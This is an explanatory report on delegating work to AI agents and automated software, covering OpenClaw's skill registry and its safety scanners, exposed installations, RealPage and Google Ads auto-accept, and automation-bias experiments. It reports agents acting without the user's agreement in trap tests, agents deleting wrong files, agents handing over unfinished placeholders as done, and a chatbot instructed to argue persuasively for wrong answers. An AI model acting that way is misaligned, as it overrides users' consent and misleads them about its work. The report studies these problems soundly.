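Xiong and Zhang (2026) copied ClawHub's listings in March, June and July 2026 for *After the Party*. The registry grew from 33,399 skills to 65,175 in the 91 days to 22 June. Of the June listings, 63% dated from March and April. New listings peaked in March and had fallen to a fraction of that level by May. Monthly changes to OpenClaw's code fell from 16,832 in May to 7,124 in June.

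Use may not have fallen along with publishing, since a skill installed in April can keep running all year. Development also continued. InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) reports a major update that changed installation, memory, skills and security, among other things. A later release, in October, had additions that included full backups and easier discovery of installed skills, according to OpenClaw's *v2026.10.1* (2026).

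Downloads are concentrated. The top 1% of skills account for 21% of all downloads and the top 10% for 47%, while half of all skills have 515 downloads or fewer. This is partly good news for anyone who wants to check skills for safety, because a review of about 6,500 of them would cover almost half the downloads. But the less popular half still adds up to nearly 12 million downloads. (A download is also not a user, since one person or program can fetch a skill many times.)

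Most skills on ClawHub show no visible sign that a user has looked at them. Xiong and Zhang found that 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72% had a comment. Of the 64,324 skills with readable text, 85.06% contained signs of privileged access, such as running commands on the computer (58%) or using the network (57%). Only 1.6% contained signs of destructive actions, such as deleting data.

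The 85% figure comes from the researchers' detector, which searches for patterns in the text, so a web address in a skill's instructions can count as a sign of network access whether or not the agent ever visits it. A skill also has to reach something outside the conversation to be of much use in an agent, so the figure is a poor measure of danger. It is more worrying that about 42,000 skills had signs of privileged access and no stars or comments. Skills with comments showed slightly more such signs on average than those without any feedback.

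ClawHub also runs three automated scanners, which often disagree. Of the 61,990 skills that all three had checked, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, but all three flagged only 446. The scanners disagreed on the other 23,702, or 38% of the skills checked.

To find out which scanner was right, two reviewers with experience in software security labelled 180 skills without seeing the scanners' results. They flagged any skill with a concern that deserved human review, a much broader category than malware. The researchers then weighted the results to represent a pool of 276 skills.

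| Scanner | Share of the reviewers' concerns it caught | Share of its flags the reviewers upheld |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | 61% | 67% |
| Static analysis, which inspects files without running them | 22% | 75% |
| VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines | 25% | 51% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged, so three clean results give a user only a little reassurance. These rates may not apply to the whole registry, because the researchers could only use skills whose current files exactly matched an archive from March. This excluded any skill added or updated since then.

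### Exposed installations and harmful skills

Ordinary users who run their own agent are also responsible for securing it, and many have not. The security company SecurityScorecard found over 15,200 OpenClaw control panels that anyone on the internet could reach. Weidener and colleagues attribute this to a default setting that accepted connections from other machines. Whoever controls the panel can potentially direct the agent and use all the access its owner gave it. OpenClaw's documentation now requires a password or similar protection before the Gateway accepts such connections.

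Pirch and colleagues count over 100 published vulnerabilities in the software by May 2026, including 5 critical and 41 high-severity ones. They also cite VirusTotal, which had documented hundreds of malicious third-party skills in February. Skills are useful because they can draw on the agent's access to files, accounts and saved passwords, but that access also makes malicious skills dangerous.

These figures count openings and traps, not people who lost money or data, and the 15,200 exposed panels were not necessarily broken into. Still, an exposed agent panel is more serious than a leaked chat history, because an intruder can act in the owner's name as well as read their data.

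Li and colleagues describe how an agent can do harm without an attacker, by misreading a vague request and deleting the wrong files or writing to the wrong person. They argue from the design and did not measure how often this happens. Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) tested it in *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, using a simulated world with invented businesses and people. In one kind of trap, the user has an unapproved draft and asks the assistant to "see what Dana thinks", and the assistant should check with the user before emailing Dana. OpenClaw, run as installed, did something the user had not agreed to in 46 of 174 trap runs, about a quarter, and completed 42% of ordinary errands.

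The researchers wrote the tasks and work for Wajo, which makes a rival assistant. Wajo's assistant completed 71% of the errands and had violations in 10 of 172 trap runs, but it had more tools than OpenClaw, so the comparison between the two is weak. OpenClaw's own violation rate is more informative, though the researchers designed these situations to induce an assistant to act.

### What users report

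In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what owners write about their agents. They collected 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names, and used an AI model to pick out first-person accounts. The model then labelled each account with the human value at stake (such as privacy, autonomy or affordability), the part of the agent involved, whether the value was met, and any result the writer described. The analysis covers 73,093 posts.

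The value was met in 54.6% of them. The share depended heavily on the kind of result the writer described, as the table shows for five of the nine kinds.

| What the post describes | Posts | Value met |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved or lost | 5,332 | 76.1% |
| How well the agent did the task | 18,646 | 67.7% |
| Money and other resources used | 6,955 | 34.7% |
| Effort of supervising the agent | 1,914 | 29.4% |
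| Harm, or harm the writer expected | 1,026 | 10.7% |

Ma and colleagues conclude that owners are mostly satisfied with what the agent delivers but mostly dissatisfied with the work of supervising it. They sorted the values into six groups, and in every group the value was met in fewer than half of the posts about supervision. The highest share was 46.9%, in the group that includes autonomy.

Some of this contrast comes from the categories. People seldom write about the effort of watching a program unless it annoys them, and a post about harm is almost bound to describe something bad. The 10.7% figure is therefore very weak evidence of how often OpenClaw causes harm. In many of these posts, owners were worried about access they had granted, but no damage had occurred yet.

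The individual posts show more clearly why supervision is a burden. Owners were content with limits they had set before the agent started and with records they could read afterwards. One who had delegated outreach for guest posts was pleased when the agent, following earlier instructions, objected to a topic outside the owner's expertise. Another kept a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise stayed out of the work. Owners disliked having to answer in the middle of a task, especially about a step they had already allowed. One ran OpenClaw on a machine with no screen, where the approval dialogs never appeared, and so kept a browser window open to authorise each step by hand.

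Owners also ran up costs without noticing. One found they were "paying Sonnet rates for 48 heartbeats a day". Their agent was using Sonnet, one of Anthropic's Claude models, to check for tasks every half hour, the default interval, and it usually found nothing to do. OpenClaw's earlier documentation warned that each check could send the model about 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of conversation history, and explained how to cut this to between 2,000 and 5,000.

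Agents sometimes failed without warning. One owner complained that free models would deliver an unfinished placeholder and move on, so the end of a run no longer meant that the task was done. Owners with this problem went back to checking the results themselves, which took some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

The sample is limited to Reddit users in OpenClaw's first months, who are likely to be keener and more technical than later users, and one prolific writer can account for many posts. The labels are uncertain too. On the 400 posts that the team used to develop the scheme, the AI model's labels matched the human ones 90% to 99% of the time, depending on the type of label. The model did noticeably worse on rare categories, and supervision effort is fairly rare. The human coders also saw the model's labels before choosing their own, which probably raised the agreement. The large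 gap between delivery and supervision would remain even with a good deal of labeling error, but the exact percentages might change.

### Owners who scaled back

In the posts that Ma and colleagues read closely, owners usually kept trying after a bad experience. They tried another model, moved the agent to another machine, or gave it easier work. One found OpenClaw worse than the alternatives and went back to a lower version to wait for improvements. Others switched to a smaller agent that cost less to run. One owner who had helped other people with their setups wrote that the setups that last are the ones whose owners can explain in one sentence what the agent does.

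Other owners instead kept extending their agent's access. One was arranging a phone number and a funded debit card for it. Posts about what the agent could do on its own were the most positive, with the value met in 77% of them, which may help explain why some owners gave it more access.

It is hard to say how many people stopped using the agent altogether. Ma and colleagues use one label for both continuing with the agent and leaving it, so their totals don't separate the two. People who quit a product also tend to stop posting about it, so a Reddit sample will miss many of them.

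There is even less evidence that owners return to fixed automations. A fixed automation is a rule such as "save every attachment from this address to this folder", which runs the same way each time without a model choosing the steps. It is cheaper and more predictable than an agent for any job that can be fully specified in advance, so one would expect some disappointed owners to go back to it. In the cases of scaling back that Ma and colleagues describe, the owners still kept an agent but asked less of it.

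A narrower job makes an agent easier to supervise, but the model still chooses the actions and the wrapper still carries them out. The owner who lets nothing go out without a human has also limited what the wrapper can do on its own. For outgoing messages, that setup is at level 5 of the automation scale, where the computer acts only after a person approves.

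## Recommendations that software carries out by default

Ordinary software can act on a model's output by applying a fixed rule to it, without a chat model or program loop. The model may be a formula that returns a single number.

### One threshold, thousands of decisions

The simplest rule of this kind compares a score with a threshold:

```
if s ≥ t: act
otherwise: leave the case to a person
```

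Some rules compare the model's score for a case, *s*, with a number, *t*, that somebody chose in advance. Lenders use such rules with credit scores. The model supplies *s*, but whoever sets *t* decides every later case at once.

Suppose a firm receives 10,000 invoices a year, 200 of which are wrong because of fraud, duplicates or mistaken amounts. A model estimates the probability that each invoice is correct. The accounting software pays any invoice whose probability reaches a set threshold and sends the rest to a clerk. The table compares two thresholds, using invented figures.

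| | Threshold 0.99 | Threshold 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices paid automatically | 7,000 | 9,500 |
| Wrong invoices among them | 14 | 100 |
| Invoices sent to a clerk | 3,000 | 500 |
| Correct invoices among them, held up for nothing | 2,814 | 400 |

A manager who lowers the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 authorises 2,500 more payments, 86 of them wrong, even though the model's scores stay the same.

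The best threshold depends on the cost *r* of checking one invoice, the loss *L* from paying a wrong one, and the clerk's catch rate *k* (the share of wrong invoices that the clerk stops). If the scores are accurate probabilities, a check is worth its cost when *k*(1 − *s*)*L* is greater than *r*, so the best threshold is *t* = 1 − *r*/(*kL*). With a €2.50 check, a €1,000 loss and a clerk who catches every wrong invoice, the threshold is 0.9975. It falls to 0.995 if the clerk catches only half of them. If the clerk catches them all but the loss is only €25, it falls to 0.90. A prediction of whether an invoice is correct doesn't include these costs, so someone at the firm has to supply them or pick a threshold without considering them.

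The number of actions can also change while the threshold stays the same. If the vendor updates the model and the new version gives higher scores, the software will pay more invoices even though no one at the firm decided that it should.

### From a suggestion on a screen to auto-accept

Firms usually automate actions in stages. At first the software only displays a recommended payment, and a clerk reads the recommendation, decides whether to follow it, and types the payment into another system. An "Accept" button removes the need to type. A button that accepts a whole page of recommendations then removes most of the clicks. With auto-accept, the software carries out recommendations without the clerk reading them, except for cases outside set limits, which still go to the clerk. Coding agents have similar auto-approval settings.

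Each stage seems like a reasonable step from the one before. In the example, 98% of invoices are correct, so a clerk who accepts everything is right 98% of the time, and the firm may well question whether it needs the clerk. But the firm also learned from the clerk's rejections where the model goes wrong. When payments are automatic, it loses that information unless somebody checks a sample afterwards.

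### RealPage and the morning rent review

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends apartment rents to landlords. The US government and several states sued it in August 2024 and later added six large landlords as defendants. The amended complaint, reprinted in the Department of Justice's *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), gives an unusually detailed account of how a vendor can turn advice into action. No trial has tested its allegations, but many of them quote RealPage's own training material.

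According to the complaint, a property manager reviewed the day's recommendations by 9:30 each morning and could accept a new rent, keep the previous day's or enter another. She could accept many recommendations at once but had to reject them one at a time, giving a written business reason for each. Preferring a different price was not enough. The reasons went to a RealPage pricing advisor, who could take a disagreement to the manager's superior.

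The software also had an auto-accept function, which skipped the morning review and approved any recommendation within set limits. By default, the limits were a change of 3% in a day and 8% in a week. Landlords could change the limits, switch the function off, or choose partial auto-accept, which applied as much of a larger change as the limit allowed. With a daily limit of 4%, for instance, a recommended rise of 5% became a rise of 4%.

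These limits restrict how fast a rent can change but not the total change. A $1,500 rent that rose by 8% a week would reach about $2,040 after four weeks without breaking the weekly limit. Such a rise is unlikely because the software is also designed to fill the building, but the limits alone would not prevent it.

The Department of Justice alleges that RealPage wanted landlords to use auto-accept and to widen its limits over time. In internal guidance, RealPage told staff to confirm that the function was on when a new client joined. If a landlord didn't want it, advisors were to suggest turning it on with limits of 0%, so that it would never accept a change. This had no immediate effect on rents, but advisors then only had to persuade the landlord to raise the limits, which was easier than persuading them to automate. One training document described the eventual aim as limits wide enough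 to amount to "accept all recommendations".

RealPage (2024) replied to its critics that customers set their own rents, have "100% discretion" to reject recommendations and are never penalized for doing so. That describes landlords' formal power accurately enough, but the dispute is over how much effort it took to reject a recommendation.

Acceptance rates depend heavily on how acceptance is defined, so they don't settle the matter. RealPage counted a recommendation as accepted if the final rent was within 1% of it. By that measure, landlords nationwide accepted 40% to 50% of recommendations for new leases between January 2017 and June 2023. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation, and over 85% within 5%. In a separate suit, the attorney general of Washington, D.C., said compliance was above 90%, according to Multifamily Dive, a trade publication.

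The 1% measure can make landlords look more independent than they were. If the software recommended a rise of 8% and partial auto-accept limited it to 3%, the final rent would be 4.6% below the recommendation and would count as a rejection, even if nobody had reviewed it. The 5% measure can make landlords look less independent than they were. Rents seldom move that far overnight, so a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would often count as following it. None of these figures separates rents that a person approved from rents that went through automatically, so they can't show how often somebody intervened.

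The settlement left auto-accept in place but changed who sets the limits. Under the proposed judgment that the Department of Justice (2025) filed that November, RealPage may offer the function only if each user individually sets the limits, including the largest rise or fall. RealPage may not impede or discourage rejections, reward landlords for accepting, or reward its own staff for getting them to accept. According to the department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), a monitor will check compliance for three years, and the judgment will last seven years but could end after four. A federal judge approved it in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case against it continued, according to WSOC-TV. Renters won nearly $360 million in separate settlements of their class actions against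 RealPage and many landlords (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

Without default limits, landlords now have to set their own and can't later say that the vendor chose them. But they can still set wide limits and leave them alone, so individual rents may go unreviewed. The judgment's restrictions on data probably matter more to tenants. With narrow exceptions, RealPage can no longer use competing landlords' private data to calculate recommendations, which also changes what the software carries out by default.

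### Google Ads and the recommendation queue

Advertisers bid to have their ads appear beside Google's search results, and Google recommends changes to their campaigns. In 2018, Google told advertisers in a letter, reproduced in Beanstalk's *Google To Auto-Generate AdWords Ads For You*, that it would write new versions of their ads and notify them. Depending on the account's settings, the new ads would start running after 14 days unless the advertiser removed them. This is level 6 on the automation scale, and advertisers who missed the notification could pay for ads that nobody at their company had read.

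Google later introduced a broader feature that advertisers have to switch on. Search Engine Land's *Google Ads rolling out auto-applied recommendations* counted over 17 types of recommendation at launch and predicted that many agencies would advise clients against it, since some recommendations might not improve results. The list later grew to 35 options, according to Search Engine Land's *Google Ads Auto Applied Recommendations*. In January 2026, Google stopped applying one type, which added new search ads.

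An advertiser chooses which types of recommendation to allow, and the software regularly applies those that are suitable. Google's *About applying recommendations automatically* describes a queue where the advertiser can see what will run on a given day and dismiss anything unsuitable. A history page lists recent changes. According to Google's *Manage auto-apply recommendations*, the account's records also show who turned the feature on and when, so an owner can trace thousands of small changes back to the person who authorised them. Advertisers who want a weekly summary by email have to turn on a separate notification. Neither help page reports how often advertisers dismiss queued changes or reverse them later, so the pages don't show whether advertisers actually use the queue to check changes.

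The main limit on the damage is that automatic changes can't raise the budget. This is stronger protection than RealPage's percentages, because it caps the total loss, however many changes go through. But the software can still waste money within the budget. It can add keywords, the search terms that trigger an ad, or change the target for what the advertiser pays to win a customer. A bad keyword can use up part of the budget on people who will never buy anything, and undoing the change doesn't recover the money.

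Google also gives advertisers a reason to respond to recommendations. It rates each account from 0 to 100% and shows how much applying each recommendation would change the rating, according to Google's *About optimization score*. Advertising agencies need a minimum rating to qualify as Google partners. However, Hopkins's *Does Optimization Score Affect Google Ads Performance* points out that dismissing a recommendation also raises the rating. An agency can therefore reject recommendations without losing its status, whereas a property manager using RealPage's software had to justify a rejection in writing and perhaps defend it to her boss.

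Google cites saved labour as a benefit of the feature. *Optimize your campaigns more efficiently*, a post by Google product manager Acosta, reports that a company called Life Cykel saved an average of 2.5 hours a week and saw its revenue grow by 329%. The time saving is plausible, because somebody no longer had to make the changes by hand. The revenue figure is much weaker evidence, because it comes from one selected customer, with no comparison to show what would have happened without the feature.

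### Bots that update software packages

Most software relies on packages that other people wrote. When a new version of a package comes out, a bot such as GitHub's Dependabot can propose the update as a pull request, a change that the project's maintainers can merge or close. The project's automated tests then run on the proposed version. Maintainers can add a rule that merges the update if the tests pass, often only when the version number indicates a small change. The test result takes the place of the score, and the bot doesn't need to call a language model.

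Without such a rule, many proposals are never merged. *Can Automated Pull Requests Encourage Software Developers to Upgrade Out-of-Date Dependencies?* (Mirhosseini and Parnin, 2017) studied 7,470 GitHub projects. Those that received automated pull requests updated their dependencies 1.6 times as often as projects without such a tool, but they merged only about a third of the proposals. Developers said they worried that updates would break their software, and many had more notifications than they could handle. Maintainers are more willing to accept security fixes. *On the Use of Dependabot Security Pull Requests* (Alfadel et al., 2021) found that JavaScript projects merged about 65% of these fixes, often within a day. Both figures cover merging in general, so they show how often projects accept a bot's proposals, not how often an automatic rule makes the wrong decision.

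The rule can block only the faulty updates that the tests detect. Hejderup and Gousios (2022), in *Can We Trust Tests to Automate Dependency Updates?*, put simple faults into the dependencies of 262 Java projects, creating over a million artificial updates. On average, the projects' tests detected 47% of the faults in packages that a project used directly and 35% of those in packages it used indirectly. Most real updates contain no such fault, but when one does, the tests may well pass anyway. A maintainer who sees that the tests have passed and presses "Merge" without reading the code will catch nothing that the rule would miss.

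Any maintainer can stop an update by closing the pull request or switching off the rule, or undo it afterwards by restoring the old version. Restoring the old version works well for a broken page, but a malicious package may have copied passwords within minutes of being installed. A project can reduce that risk by waiting a few days before it merges a new release, which gives others time to find the problem but also delays security fixes.

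### When auto-accept beats manual review

The case for auto-accept starts with people's limited time to check things. Suppose the firm with 10,000 invoices has 250 hours a year for checking. If the clerk reviews every invoice, each gets a minute and a half. If the software pays the 7,000 that score at least 0.99, the clerk has five minutes for each of the other 3,000. Now suppose, again with invented figures, that the clerk catches 40% of wrong invoices in a minute and a half and 90% in five minutes. Reviewing everything lets 120 wrong invoices through. With auto-accept, the software pays 14 wrong invoices and the clerk misses about 19, for a total of about 33.

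This advantage depends on the scores. Reviewing every invoice, even at a minute and a half each, would be better if more than about 111 of the 200 wrong invoices scored above 0.99, perhaps because fraudsters had learned what a convincing invoice looks like. The firm therefore has to keep checking a sample of the automatic payments. Checking one in 50 would mean 140 checks a year, enough to reveal a serious failure but not a small one. These checks would usually find nothing at the expected error rate, but they would find about four errors if 3% of the payments became wrong.

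Auto-accept is most defensible when decisions are frequent enough to measure, mistakes are discovered soon, and somebody can easily reverse them. Routine package updates fit this description fairly well, at least in projects with good tests. Advertising changes fit it less well because money already spent can't be recovered, although the budget limits the loss.

Applying recommended rents by default seems to suit landlords, because the software recommends rents daily and landlords can measure the revenue and correct today's price tomorrow. But a tenant who signs at today's price is usually bound for a year. The lawsuits also allege that competing landlords were charging more than they would have independently. A landlord's figures can't reveal that harm, because a high rent is recorded as a success. Having a manager check every recommendation wouldn't solve this, because a careful manager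 working for the landlord would have good reason to approve a profitable rent.

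## What experiments show about people following machine advice

The value of having a person review a model's recommendations depends largely on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they stop. The invoice example used invented catch rates of 40% and 90%. Researchers have measured real ones since the 1990s, first with students in flight simulators, then with doctors, and recently with people who discuss their answers with a chatbot.

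Researchers use the term automation bias for two kinds of error. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or without checking the evidence at hand. For example, a clerk might pay a fraudulent invoice because the software recommended it. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when a clerk overlooks a duplicate invoice because the software gave no warning. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than their own judgement.

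### When a second look reduces errors

Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to pay an invoice. Let *e* be the share of the machine's answers that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate, and *f* the share of correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overrides. After the review, the remaining errors are the wrong answers that the reviewer let through and the right answers that the reviewer spoiled:

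final error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the machine is wrong 10% of the time (*e*) and the reviewer overrides 2% of its correct answers (*f*). If the reviewer catches and corrects 40% of the machine's errors, the final error rate is 6% + 1.8%, or 7.8%, so the review helps. If the reviewer catches only 10% of them, the final error rate is 9% + 1.8%, or 10.8%, and the firm would make fewer mistakes without a reviewer. Review reduces errors only when the catch rate is above (1 − *e*)*f*/*e*, which is 18% here.

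The break-even rate rises steeply as the machine improves. The table keeps *f* at 2%.

| Machine's error rate | Catch rate needed for review to break even |
|---|---|
| 20% | 8% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 2% | 98% |
| 1% | No catch rate is high enough |

In the last row, a reviewer who caught every mistake would still leave an error rate of 1.98%, almost twice the machine's own. A review that made sense with an older model can therefore do harm with a newer one, unless the reviewer becomes more cautious about overriding it.

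The formula weights all errors equally. If paying a fraudster costs a hundred times as much as delaying a genuine invoice, a review can be worthwhile at a much lower catch rate.

### Students in a flight simulator

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who had a computer aid in a simulated flight task with people who had none. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, appears to describe the same experiment in more detail. Eighty students each flew eight short flights, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had an aid that announced events and told them which button to press. The researchers told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but that the aid was not.

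The flights contained 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of these students followed all six.

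They did this even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing about 81% on average when the true figure was 94%. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors of both kinds.

The 1999 paper's abstract stresses that people without the aid did better, which is true for the events that the aid missed. Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. But a program that simply carried out the aid's instructions would have scored 88, less than one point below the students who had the aid. Those students caught 47% of the aid's errors, but they also failed to respond correctly to 5.6% of the events that it handled correctly. At that failure rate, they needed to catch 41% of its errors just to match the program.

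These participants were students working for course credit with a simple aid from the 1990s, but trained pilots are also vulnerable. Mosier, Skitka and Heers gave pilots tasks like those of professional airline crews in a simulator. When describing their decisions afterwards, the pilots were likely to remember warning signs that they had expected but that had not been there.

### Doctors and wrong suggestions

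In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each image came with a suggested category, which the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column of the table combines the two measured rates for a set in which 30% of the suggestions are wrong, as in those 40.

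| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

A radiologist who accepted every suggestion would have been wrong 30% of the time. Only the very experienced group had a lower error rate, and the difference was small.

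The figures don't reliably predict how radiologists would perform in a working clinic. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated, so the study measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI. Every image came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how well the same radiologists would have done alone. Choosing a category also takes judgement, and some of the errors on images with correct suggestions were probably ordinary disagreements between radiologists.

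In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI findings, some of which were false alarms. On the scans with false alarms, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Each group had only three readers, so one unusually cautious person could have changed the result.

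The effect can also be fairly small. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, saw an AI estimate, and could then revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. Of those changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The 38 are about 7% of all assessments, close to the 6% that *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites from a study of an older diagnostic program. Both percentages understate how often doctors followed the advice when it was wrong, because the totals include cases where it was right.

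*Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study of real patients' heart tracings that a computer had wrongly read as showing atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of the cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drug treatment.

The best-controlled test with a language model is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in how to use language models and evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, since superseded. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three cases. About 70% in both groups chose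 to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with sound recommendations and 76.1% with flawed ones. These averages seem to cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about twice as large. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it shows how much worse physicians did with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with none.

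Other trials compare doctors who use AI with doctors who don't, and with AI alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In 2024, Goh and colleagues found that access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after theirs, but they didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. A likely explanation, based on the formula, is that doctors who overrule a more accurate machine often replace a right answer with a wrong one.

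### Chatbots that argue for the wrong answer

Older decision aids only displayed a recommendation, but a chatbot can defend its answer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about physics and probability, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that is no longer available. The researchers assigned the model an answer to defend and allowed it to give false information. On the first four questions, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

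In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% adopted the model's fifth answer if its first four had been right, and 61% did if all four had been wrong. Without that feedback, the model's record made almost no difference (90% and 89%).

The third experiment, with 420 students, was a harder test for the model because the fifth question was now one that the student had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the model defended the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with the model, while others saw only a one-line hint with its answer. The table shows how many gave up the right answer.

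| Advice and feedback | Model right on the first four | Model wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. The overall difference between conversations (42%) and hints (17%) is much clearer. A reviewer who asks a chatbot to justify a doubtful recommendation may therefore be less likely to reject it than one who does not ask.

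The researchers had instructed the model to be as persuasive as possible, so a mistaken chatbot without that instruction would probably convince fewer people. The students also had nothing at stake and couldn't look anything up. Even so, they relied heavily on the model from the first conversation, and their reliance fell only when feedback showed that the model was wrong. In a fourth experiment, participants followed a language model 83% of the time and a human adviser 65% of the time.

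### People who reject good advice

Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) coined the term "algorithm aversion". They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, and had therefore seen it make mistakes, were less willing to rely on it than people who had not, even if they had seen it outperform a human. In the review formula, such people have a high *f*, so they may make the final result worse even if they catch many errors.

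Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) looked for automation bias in public administration and didn't find it. In their experiments in the Netherlands, participants judged a teacher using a prediction of the teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. Some participants were told that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, and an experiment with civil servants had the same result. In one of the experiments, participants followed a prediction of poor performance more readily when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

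This is good evidence that a computer's prediction doesn't automatically carry more authority than a person's. But it doesn't show that officials resist wrong predictions, because they might follow a mistaken expert just as often. An office that wants to know whether its reviewers are useful needs to know how often they catch wrong predictions, and comparing two kinds of adviser doesn't measure that.

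In *'Just like I thought'*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a system that predicts where crime will occur. They trusted and followed recommendations that matched their professional intuition. This suggests that reviewers can correct a machine when its mistake looks wrong to them, but will miss any mistake they would have made themselves. They may also overrule the machine when their intuition is wrong.

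Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, found that some groups follow wrong advice much less often than others. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own side, based on the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9%.

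Cadets and members of the public both reportedly rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias, but that figure is doubtful. Each of the 702 members of the public played five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 1,560 rounds should have had it. The analysis covers 1,592 rounds, so it probably includes some in which the advice matched the person's first answer. People who were right from the start and kept their answer would then count as having rejected good advice. The same problem would affect the rates for wrong advice, but the difference between cadets and the public should still be informative.

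Kahn and colleagues think that military education and training with AI may explain the gap, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets were better at the task in practice rounds, and they took part in 2025, three years after the public did. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when told testing was still under way, while the public responded almost identically to the two descriptions.

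### Experience, workload and rare errors

Experts in a task can usually compare the machine's view with their own, which may be why the most experienced radiologists did best. The wider evidence is mixed. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed research on automation bias, focusing on health care and the simpler decision aids of the time. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology*, which draws on their review, says people rely less on technology as they become more confident in their own decisions. But clinicians who become very familiar with a system may start to doubt their instincts and accept its errors.

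Experience with AI has a different effect from experience with the task. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) ran the aircraft experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, and the comparison group for the cadets came from this survey. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, and over-reliance levelled off among those who knew more. If this pattern holds at work, a short introduction to AI could make some staff trust it too much.

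Heavy workloads, complex tasks and time pressure make automation bias more likely, according to *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, an article about liability for medical AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, however, time pressure did not change the frequency of automation bias, which stayed at about 7%, although when experts followed wrong advice under time pressure, their estimates were further from the truth.

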